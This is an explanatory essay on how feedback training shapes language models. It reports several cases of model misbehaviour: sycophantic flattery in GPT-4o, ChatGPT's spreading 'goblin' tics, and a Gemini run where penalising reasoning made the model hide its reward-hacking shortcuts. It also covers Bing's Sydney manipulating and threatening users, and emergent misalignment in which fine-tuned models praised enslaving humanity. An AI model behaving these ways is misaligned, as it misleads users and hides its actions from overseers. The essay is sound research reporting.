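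Yao and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model moved towards B, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources. But when the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason, the three base models they could test usually kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave in more often. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Further training on preferences reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

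That seems to contradict the first row of the table, where base models gave up more correct answers than finished ones did, but the two tests are very different. The test in the table uses increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented citations, and another language model grades the free-form replies, which base models often garble. *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a 2026 audit of that test, criticizes it for varying the timing and strength of the pushback together. It is therefore hard to say from these figures alone whether post-training makes a model more or less likely to back down.

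### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Earlier research made it predictable that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would push GPT-4o towards flattery. A researcher had warned in 2021 about models that "single-mindedly pursue human approval", Sharma and colleagues had shown that reward models sometimes score agreement above truth, and Williams and colleagues had tested almost the same kind of feedback.

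Nobody seems to have predicted how flattering the update would make GPT-4o. That depended on the weights of several rewards, the other changes in the update and the habits GPT-4o already had, and research gave no way to calculate their combined effect. Even with a known reward model, the outcome can be hard to guess. Sharma and colleagues found that during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards what users liked and it repeated their mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

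The flattery was an unforeseen effect of training, since OpenAI expected a subtle change and got a drastic one. Varying outputs were hardly the problem, because users complained that ChatGPT praised nearly everything. OpenAI could have caught the effect without a theory of it, by asking the old and new versions for opinions on a few hundred bad ideas and counting the approving answers from each.

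Such a count would still have depended on how the requests were worded. *SyPS* (2026) reports that models' sycophancy varies with how users describe the same situation, and that tests with a single neutral prompt may understate the risk, since real users often express distress or ask for validation. The soggy cereal cafe would have been easy to include, but requests for deeply personal advice would have been harder to anticipate. OpenAI said people had started using ChatGPT for such advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

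## ChatGPT's goblins, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, the newest model in ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%.

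The creatures appeared mainly in metaphors, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. A 175% increase means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often, but the company gave no absolute rate, so it may still have been rare. Its use rose further after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and published its findings on April 29 in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

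### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot, which added a description of it to the system prompt. The description for "Nerdy" was of a playful and wise mentor, and it told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the goblins would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet fashion.

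The wording of the prompt could explain some of this, since a playful nerd might well bring up goblins without any special training. But it didn't explain as well why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

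That percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The advantage need not have been large, because by the formula for the KL optimum, a reward lead of 0.1 makes a reply 7.4 times as probable, relative to its rivals, when β is 0.05.

The audit also doesn't show that the reward responded to the word itself. Replies with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same reply and scoring it again. The word can spread in either case, because training makes a whole reply more probable, including any words that didn't affect its score. The condition that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy also applies to goblins.

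### How the habit left its setting

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the researchers found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

A simple explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that makes goblins more probable in Nerdy replies also affects replies to other prompts. The network computes a number for each candidate token, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Suppose training raises the number for "goblin" by 1.6 in every context. Since exp(1.6) is about 5, a rare word becomes about five times as common everywhere. If 1% of Nerdy replies and 0.01% of other replies mentioned goblins before training, roughly 5% and 0.05% would mention them afterward.

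Real updates are unlikely to be this uniform, and OpenAI doesn't describe the mechanism in this much detail. But the example fits both of OpenAI's findings, that the habit spreads to every setting and that it remains far more common in the Nerdy one.

A KL penalty would do little to stop this. Raising the share of ordinary replies with goblins from 0.01% to 0.05% could add as little as about 0.0004 to the KL divergence for those prompts. OpenAI's final summarisation models of 2020 had divergences of 14 and 18.

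Some habits may also spread more easily than others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied this with a transformer that learned multiplication from an automatic checker, where certain wrong answers could also earn a reward. Correct answers differ from one problem to the next, and they had almost no coherence across prompts (0.03 on the study's measure). A wrong answer that worked on every problem did not have this limitation. The study also found that sharing across prompts can either suppress or amplify such exploits. Still, "goblin" resembles the universal wrong answer in that it fits into a metaphor about almost anything, while the useful content of a reply depends on the question.

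The second way the habit spread was through training data. Developers often reuse text that a model generated during reinforcement learning as examples for SFT. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the replies it generates during training.
4. Some of those replies become SFT data.
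5. The model learns to imitate them, and the word becomes more common still.

If rewards continue to favour "goblin", the next round of reinforcement learning starts with more examples to reinforce. SFT also separates the word from the Nerdy prompt, because a model that imitates a reply learns to use the word whether or not the prompt is included. Reused data can then carry the habit into a new model that never received the original reward. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

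Other kinds of training, like reinforcement learning, can affect a model's behaviour outside the intended setting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model that was taught an invented token meant to mark a "quarantine" setting, then fine-tuned on risky advice given in that setting. The model could still show the bad behaviour without the token if the prompt contained similar cues, such as a mention of "quarantine mode". Even a prompt that negated the quarantine often triggered the behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

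In other cases, developers want a habit to carry over to other prompts. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to complete tasks without using more authority than they required. The agent trained under a long prompt that included reminders to do this. When the researchers cut the prompt to one line, the trained agent's rate of safe success barely changed, from 97.6% to 97.4%, while the untrained model's fell from 61.7% to 58.0%. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its Nerdy style to appear only under the Nerdy prompt, but nothing in the reward confined it there.

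### Retiring the personality, but not the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 dropped. Based on the earlier figures, if former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any change to the model.

For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that shows how much of the increase came from the SFT data and how much from rewards still in use when training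 began.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". People found this line soon after the model's release in April. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), so many people talked about it that OpenAI apparently felt it had to explain.

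A prompt can suppress a habit without removing it from the weights. In 2025, OpenAI used a prompt to reduce GPT-4o's flattery before rolling back the update that caused it. OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without the instruction against mentioning goblins, for users who wanted to let the creatures "run free".

### Was this RLHF?

The goblins came from reinforcement learning on a reward for style, but OpenAI does not say that the reward came from people's comparisons, as in RLHF. It refers only to a "reward signal" designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It mentions preference data only as one of the places where a model's outputs may be reused.

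OpenAI could plausibly have built such a reward in at least two ways. It could have asked labellers which of two replies better fit the nerdy personality and trained a reward model on their choices, which would be RLHF. Or it could have had a language model score each reply against the description of the personality, much as Anthropic had an AI judge replies against written principles. OpenAI's phrase "personality instruction-following training" fits the second method slightly better, since a model can check a reply against an instruction, but labellers can do that too.

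The explanation depends partly on whether people or a language model judged the replies. If people did, they may have enjoyed the goblins at first. A labeller who sees one pair of replies at a time can't tell that the same joke appears in thousands of others. If a language model did the scoring, its preference for creatures could have come from its own training, even if no person liked them. OpenAI hasn't explained why the reward favoured creatures.

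The goblins are a well-documented unforeseen effect of reinforcement learning, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether RLHF caused them. They are also a poor example of output variability, since users complained that ChatGPT kept repeating the same word.

### A penalty on the wrong text

A case at Google involved a penalty instead of a reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. References to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

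According to a passage from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), solution features associated with reward hacking also became 26% more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, references to hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a likely cause of their decline in the first run. OpenAI's goblin report has no such comparison.

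The effect arose because a model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and the second option scored better where the shortcut still earned a reward. In the formula for the KL optimum, a penalty of p for stating the shortcut multiplies the odds of using it without stating it, rather than using it and stating it, by exp(p/β). The observed odds rose from about 0.13 to 0.57, or 4.5 times, which is what a penalty of 1.5β would produce.

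### Tracing a cause and forecasting an effect

Someone who knew about Google's mistake could have forecast the direction of the change before the run began. OpenAI had already argued that developers should avoid applying reinforcement learning pressure to a model's reasoning, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, an interview with a technical lead of Google's earlier Gemini 2.5, discussed that advice. The size of the change would have been much harder to forecast. The 1.5β figure comes from the results, and predicting it would have required knowing how reliably the penalty caught open references and how far training would go.

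Even the direction of the change was hard to predict with the goblins. A reward for playfulness could reasonably be expected to produce some verbal tics, and these might appear outside the Nerdy personality, but nothing in the description of a nerdy mentor suggested mentions of gremlins or pigeons.

OpenAI could trace the goblins afterwards because it had a word to search for and outputs from training, and could see how each reward scored them. It didn't need to understand the network's internal workings, and its explanation does not cover them. In principle, researchers could have run the same audit before training by sampling replies and checking which words went with high scores. But they would have had to check every word and turn of phrase, and many would have scored well, including the playful ones that the reward was supposed to encourage. Somebody would then have had to pick out "goblin"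 as the one that would become a nuisance after several generations of models. OpenAI's first check included the word only because one researcher had happened to notice it.

Researchers are trying to make this kind of analysis more systematic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. Until now, people have mostly relied on qualitative argument to answer that question. If a developer chose to measure a particular habit, it could use the framework to catch that habit growing during training.

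## Unpredictable behaviour where RLHF was absent or unconfirmed

Training on a reward produced the copying summarisers, the flattering GPT-4o and ChatGPT's goblins, but those cases can't show what the same models would have done without it. Language models that behaved unexpectedly without RLHF, or with training that outsiders can't confirm, are a better test of whether RLHF is to blame.

### Three explanations

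One explanation is that RLHF replaces a goal people understand with one they don't. A commenter made this case in the discussion of Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF. The probabilities that a base model gives to tokens have a clear meaning, because pretraining checks them against an enormous amount of real text. After fine-tuning, they reflect how good a continuation is by some standard that the network picked up from far less data. Developers hope this standard is something like helpfulness and honesty, but nobody knows whether it is. The commenter suspected that ChatGPT gave some false but politically comfortable answers because raters preferred them, and saw no way to tell whether the model internally treated those answers as true. (The commenter thought SFT had the same problem.)

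Christiano replied that we know exactly what developers train both kinds of model for, accurate prediction in one case and high reward in the other. But he said we don't know what either network ends up pursuing, because many different internal procedures could earn the same score. The commenter answered that the amount of data matters, because a network trained on so much text has probably become good at predicting it, while a small set of biased comparisons leaves more room to learn the wrong thing.

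That is a reasonable argument about how well a network learns its task. It is less useful for forecasting what the network will write, because a good predictor of human text will continue a swindler's letter as the swindler would.

Another participant accepted that a base model can write a swindler's lines, but thought base models were safer in one respect, because pretraining penalises every bias in the predictions and so gives the network no incentive of its own to deceive anyone. Christiano didn't see why this made a practical difference, since both kinds of model produce text that affects people. But he agreed that a model trained with RLHF would probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if that meant manipulating them.

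A rival explanation attributes the unpredictability to large neural networks in general. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions, as a gardener does for a plant, but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not the billions of numbers it produces. All three writers treat RLHF as just a later stage of this process. Amodei concludes that interpretability research should speed up, while Yudkowsky and Soares want the development of superhuman AI to stop.

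Christiano thinks people overestimate the effect of RLHF compared with the training developers would otherwise use, though he does not say that post-training changes little. When a participant argued that RLHF distorts a model's picture of the world in unintuitive ways, he answered that almost all the differences under discussion already appear with SFT.

Base models should surprise people less than tuned models do if the commenter is right, but they should still surprise people if Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Christiano's view implies that supervised training on similar data should produce much the same oddities as RLHF, which is compatible with the idea that networks are grown.

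### Predictable on average

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how hard large pretrained models are to predict. Anthropic published the paper two months before its first assistant trained with RLHF. The paper points out that a model's average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, parameters and computing power. A company can therefore estimate in advance how well its next model will predict text, but not which abilities the model will have.

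GPT-3's arithmetic is a clear example of a skill that improved abruptly as models grew. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, the collection of exam questions later used to test GPT-4's calibration. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, little better than guessing, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

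Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. A rough calculation shows how both can be true of a language model. Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer to an addition problem, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0 when the model learns to add. The average loss then falls by 0.000005, which is far too little to see on the curve.

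Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that abilities which seem to appear abruptly often improve smoothly under a measure that gives partial credit. If an answer has three digits and errors in them are independent, a rise in whole-answer accuracy from 1% to 8% to 80% corresponds to a much gentler rise in per-digit accuracy, from about 22% to 43% to 93%. But users need the whole sum to be right, and it would still have been hard to predict the size at which a model would become useful for it.

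Other abilities stay unknown until somebody tries the right prompt. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and had them predict who would reoffend, a task the models had not been trained for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a risk score that uses 137 facts about each defendant. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The researchers don't think language models should ever do this job. They chose the example to show that a harmful ability can appear as models get larger without anyone noticing.

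### The order of four film reviews

Base models can also respond erratically to small changes in a prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four labelled examples and had it judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. With a 2.7-billion-parameter version, changing the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Accuracy could still vary widely with larger versions or with 16 examples.

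The researchers found three causes. GPT-3 favoured labels frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of it, and words common in its pretraining text. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. In a test with 14 equally common categories, it picked "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Together these biases mostly shift all the answers in one direction, so Zhao and colleagues could correct them. They replaced the review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative, and in one case GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each answer's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and rescaled the results. Under that prompt, a review that had scored 60% positive would drop to 48% and be labelled negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

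This was a serious kind of unpredictability in a model with no post-training. Once someone had measured it, it was fairly easy to explain and partly fix without looking inside the network.

It's less clear whether post-training makes models more or less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-following versions on ARC, a set of school science questions, and finds that almost all of the tuned versions are less sensitive. *POSIX* (2024) finds that tuned versions are more sensitive to most kinds of rewording, with a large difference for the OLMo models and a small one for Mistral. That agrees with the Llama 2 result in *Mapping from Meaning*.

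*POSIX* fine-tuned two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on instructions alone. In most cases these were more sensitive than the companies' chat versions. That counts against RLHF as the cause, though the chat versions also had different supervised data. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) criticises most studies in this literature for comparing finished models instead of measuring one model before and after a particular kind of training.

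### The model that liked 97

In November 2022, a researcher who writes as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the best-known attempt to blame RLHF for a model's strange outputs. The essay was about text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model on OpenAI's API that had not been trained with RLHF. "Mode collapse" means that a model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs.

When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no single answer to this question. It gave many words in this reply a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The original GPT-3, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Slightly rewording the prompt usually left text-davinci-002's most likely number unchanged, but an entirely different prompt could change it. Telling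 the model that the number came from a fair die made the highest number the most likely.

The model also returned to its usual phrases after an interruption. Janus edited the answer about bugs partway through, adding the claim that some people naively mistake shadows for substance. The model worked the change into the next sentence and then repeated its earlier closing sentence word for word.

Making the sampling more random didn't restore variety. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they became gibberish. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives have 0.1% each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.9, the sensible alternatives together rise to only about 10%, while the nonsensical tokens rise to 51% because there are so many of them.

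The essay's original title attributed this behaviour to RLHF, but the essay now opens with a correction, because several sources told janus that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a different method. Janus had previously discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had objected to the RLHF explanation. The explanation seemed plausible because pretraining rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities, while reinforcement learning doesn't.

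OpenAI later named the method FeedME. It is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Text-davinci-002 therefore learned from human judgments by imitating these answers. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO and a reward model.

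Imitation of highly rated answers is closer to RLHF than it sounds. Let s(y) be the chance that a labeller gives reply y full marks, and ρ(y) the probability that the model writing the samples produces it. The replies with full marks then contain y in proportion to ρ(y) s(y), and a model that imitates them perfectly has

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) s(y)

This is the formula for the KL optimum with a reward of β log s(y). If labellers give full marks to half of the evasive replies and a tenth of the blunt ones, one round of imitation multiplies the odds of an evasive reply by 5. Four rounds, each using samples from the previous model, would multiply them by 625. Under RLHF with β at 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, a reward gap of 0.13 also multiplies the odds by about 625. A round of supervised training therefore shifts the odds less than RLHF does, but in the same direction.

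Training on top-rated answers can also make a model repetitive without making it badly calibrated. If most of the top-rated answers to awkward questions began by denying that there was one answer, a well-calibrated predictor of such answers would begin that way nearly every time. But this doesn't easily explain everything janus saw. One test was a story in the style of the forum 4chan about a lawyer whom a Google engineer had hired to represent a chatbot. The narrator kept walking out just as the story was getting started, and OpenAI's labellers are unlikely to have rated many stories like that.

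### Why the correction does not clear RLHF

RLHF may have influenced text-davinci-002 through its training samples. Jan Leike said that these came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If some of them were trained with RLHF and were already repetitive, FeedME would have passed that repetitiveness on to text-davinci-002.

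There is also direct evidence that RLHF can cause collapse when developers over-train a model with it. The over-trained summariser of 2020, whose scores rose while its summaries got worse, wrote nearly everything in one desperate-sounding template, including misspellings such as "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise". Christiano told janus about another OpenAI model, accidentally over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment, that steered every story to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began another one that had a wedding in it.

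In March 2023, researchers at the AI company Conjecture, where janus had also worked, compared the later models in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. Text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, did not settle on 97. Across four prompts for a random number, the base model didn't consistently vary more than the two tuned ones. Even the 4chan story turned out to be less telling than it had looked. The researchers ran it ten times with the original GPT-3, and in six of them somebody left. (They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model repeat itself more.)

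The researchers suggest that the KL penalty keeps outputs varied, because a policy that stays close to its starting model must have a similar spread of outputs. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. If the KL penalty is weak (a small β), however, the optimal policy can have a very narrow range of outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a similar argument about common settings, including a weak penalty combined with equal rewards for all correct answers.

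A reader of the Conjecture post, however, spent hours asking text-davinci-003 for Japanese verse without getting one usable poem. It wrote greeting-card sentiment whatever he tried, while text-davinci-002 changed subjects and forms easily. He also objected to measuring variety one token at a time. A model's stories may all end in a wedding but still vary in wording along the way, so its spread of probabilities at each step can look normal.

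The comparison doesn't settle which method narrows a model more, because it involves only a handful of prompts and the two models may have differed in data as well as method. But text-davinci-002 does show that a model can become persistently repetitive without reinforcement learning, as Christiano's view implies. People found RLHF such a plausible cause that for months nobody checked whether OpenAI had used it.

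### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love for him and tried to convince him that his marriage was unhappy. It insisted to another user that the year was still 2022 and scolded him for disagreeing, and it threatened others.

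Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and within days it limited them to five turns. In March it confirmed that the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4. It has not publicly explained how it or OpenAI tuned that version for Bing, so nobody outside the two companies can say whether Sydney was trained with RLHF.

In his argument with Christiano, Habryka relied on a guess that Sydney had not been trained with RLHF. The guess came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who based it mainly on how the chatbot behaved. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF. The participant who blamed poor supervised training pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had RLHF.

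Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to either kind of training. It searched the web and added what it found to its prompt, and some users published pages to steer it. Its conversations could initially run very long. A language model continues the text it is given, so one hostile reply can make another more likely. Capping conversations at five turns limits how far this can build up, without changing the model's weights.

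Sydney is therefore weak evidence for any of the three explanations. If it had no RLHF, then a chatbot can behave very badly without it, and Habryka may be right that RLHF would have made Sydney less hostile. If it did have RLHF, the hostility could be a side effect of that training, or behaviour learned in pretraining that too little RLHF had failed to remove.

### Hostility learned from insecure code

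In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found a much cleaner case, apparently by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. This was ordinary supervised training, without comparisons or rewards. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also became hostile in conversations unrelated to code.

The study appeared in Nature in January 2026. According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Its answers to requests for philosophical thoughts could include the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

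*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls in which the effect did not appear. In one, the answers contained secure code, so fine-tuning on programming isn't enough to cause it. In the other, the requests presented the insecure code as educational, so flaws in the code aren't enough either. It seems to matter that the answer harms a user who hasn't asked for flawed code.

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Both had undergone post-training before the experiment, and GPT-4o's had included reinforcement learning, but the training that produced the hostility used only imitation. This is strong evidence against the idea that unforeseen effects need a learned reward, and it fits the account that Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares give. The behaviour was also unpredictable from one answer to the next. About four in five answers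 to the chosen questions were still acceptable, so a user who asked only once would probably have noticed nothing.

Edward Turner and colleagues later got the same result with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In one experiment, training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, was enough to produce it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, in models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Supervised training and reinforcement learning can therefore both cause broad misalignment, which is again roughly what Christiano's view implies.

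### Forecasting the spread

Nature Asia reported that it remained unclear how bad behaviour spreads from one task to others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that this spread is at least partly predictable. They used 12 combinations of six open models and four sets of harmful training data, along with 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Their method has four steps.

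1. Before the harmful training, run the training prompts through the model and record the activity in one of its middle layers at the last token of each.
2. Average these records to find the centre of the training data.
3. Do the same for each test prompt, and measure how far its activity lies from that centre.
4. Carry out the harmful training, then have GPT-5.4 score the model's answers to the test prompts for evilness, from 0 to 100.

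Prompts closer to the centre drew more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance increased. The correlation was −0.07 for the same models without the harmful training, so the pattern isn't just due to some prompts drawing worse answers from any model.

The figure makes individual forecasts look better than they are. It compares average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise, and it uses the layer that worked best, though many other layers showed the same trend. The scores are also rough, with a correlation of about 0.6 between GPT-5.4's and a human's. In the medical, financial and sports data, but not the insecure code data, prompts near the centre were also more open-ended, so part of the pattern may reflect how much freedom the prompt allowed.

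The format of the training data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, so that a question about donating blood became a programming task with the same wrong answer. They also rewrote the unpopular tastes as code and the insecure code as advice. Changing only the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the length of the answers in the training data could mislead researchers. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first round and recovered after only 40 safe examples. The second round of risky advice had little effect, as if the safe examples had made the model resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the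 lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

They also tried a standard set of harmful requests, and the training had not made the model much more willing to help with them. It had made the model give harmful answers to harmless questions, so a company that tested only with harmful requests could have missed the problem.

The distance measure would not have given any warning either. Its main version depends only on the prompts in the training data, so pairing the same programming requests with secure code would give the same distances. It can indicate which conversations would be worst affected if the training made the model hostile, but not whether the training would do so.

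## What feedback training changes inside a model

The distance measure in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* used a model's activity only from before the harmful training, so it could not show what the training did to the network. Other researchers compare the inside of the same model before and after training, which is the most direct way to address unexplained behaviour.

Few of these studies isolate RLHF. Some compare a base model with a finished chat model, and others examine a short extra round of fine-tuning, so it matters which stage of training each one covers.

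### Directions and features

When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, here called the layer's activity. In GPT-2 medium, the list has 1,024 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, if the arrow extends far in a "toxic" direction, insults become more likely.

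Researchers can find such a direction by training a simple classifier on the activity that labelled texts produce. To check that the direction affects behaviour and doesn't just accompany it, they use a technique called steering. They add the direction to the activity or subtract it while the model is writing, and see whether the output changes.

A classifier finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

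activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction in the current text. Nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and interpret each one by reading the texts in which it is strongest. A feature that is stronger on the same prompts after training may help explain what changed.

### Toxic output after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, a base model, so SFT can't account for the results. They used GPT-2 to generate the preference pairs instead of asking people to compare responses. For each opening from Wikipedia, GPT-2 produced the preferred continuation, and GPT-2 steered towards toxicity produced the rejected one. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs.

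The researchers first looked for the source of toxic text in the base model. They trained a classifier on the last layer's activity that distinguished toxic comments from others 94% of the time, and used it to define a toxic direction. They then searched for neurons that push the activity in that direction. Each of these neurons has one set of weights that determines when it activates and another that determines what it then adds to the activity. Some of the neurons they found made swearing and insults more likely.

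The table shows toxicity, scored by an automatic tool on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke it, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Base model with the toxic direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO and a small edit to the weights | 0.458 | 23.3 |

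DPO more than halved the toxicity but barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the network. Small changes in earlier layers shifted the activity so that the toxic neurons activated less.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. About 78,000 neurons come before the layer that contains one of the most toxic ones. If each contributed just 0.0001 in the same direction, the total shift would be 7.8. If their contributions pointed in random directions, the total would be only about 0.03. (These contributions are invented.)

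The model therefore still had the ability to write toxic text, and the small edit restored the behaviour. This agrees with the formula for the KL optimum, where a low reward makes a reply less probable but never impossible. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's pull towards the starting model spread the change so thinly, though they did not test this. A short training run might also leave most weights nearly unchanged.

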